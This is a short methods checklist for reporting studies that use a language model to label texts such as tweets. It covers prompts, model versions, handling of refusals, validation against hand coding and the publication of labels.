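| What to report | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| The definition, the codebook and the exact prompt | Whether the model and the coders had the same instructions |
| The model version, its settings and the dates of use | Whether anyone can repeat the coding |
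| How answers became labels, and what happened to refusals | Whether missing texts could bias the result |
| Every model and prompt tried, and the rule for choosing among them | Whether the choice could have produced the finding |
| The performance required, with the reason, set in advance | Whether the researcher lowered the standard afterwards |
| How many texts people coded, and how the researcher drew them | Which population the results cover, and how precisely |
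| The coders' backgrounds, training and agreement | How far to trust the reference labels |
| The four cell counts for each group or language | Whether error rates differ where the study makes a comparison |
| The main result from hand coding alone, from the model's labels, and after correction | How much the conclusion depends on the model |

Most of these items take a few lines in an appendix. The researcher should also publish the prompts, the code and both sets of labels, as far as privacy and platform rules allow. If the company later withdraws the model, other researchers can still use the hand-coded tweets to test its replacement. Once the labels are public, however, they may end up in a future model's training data.
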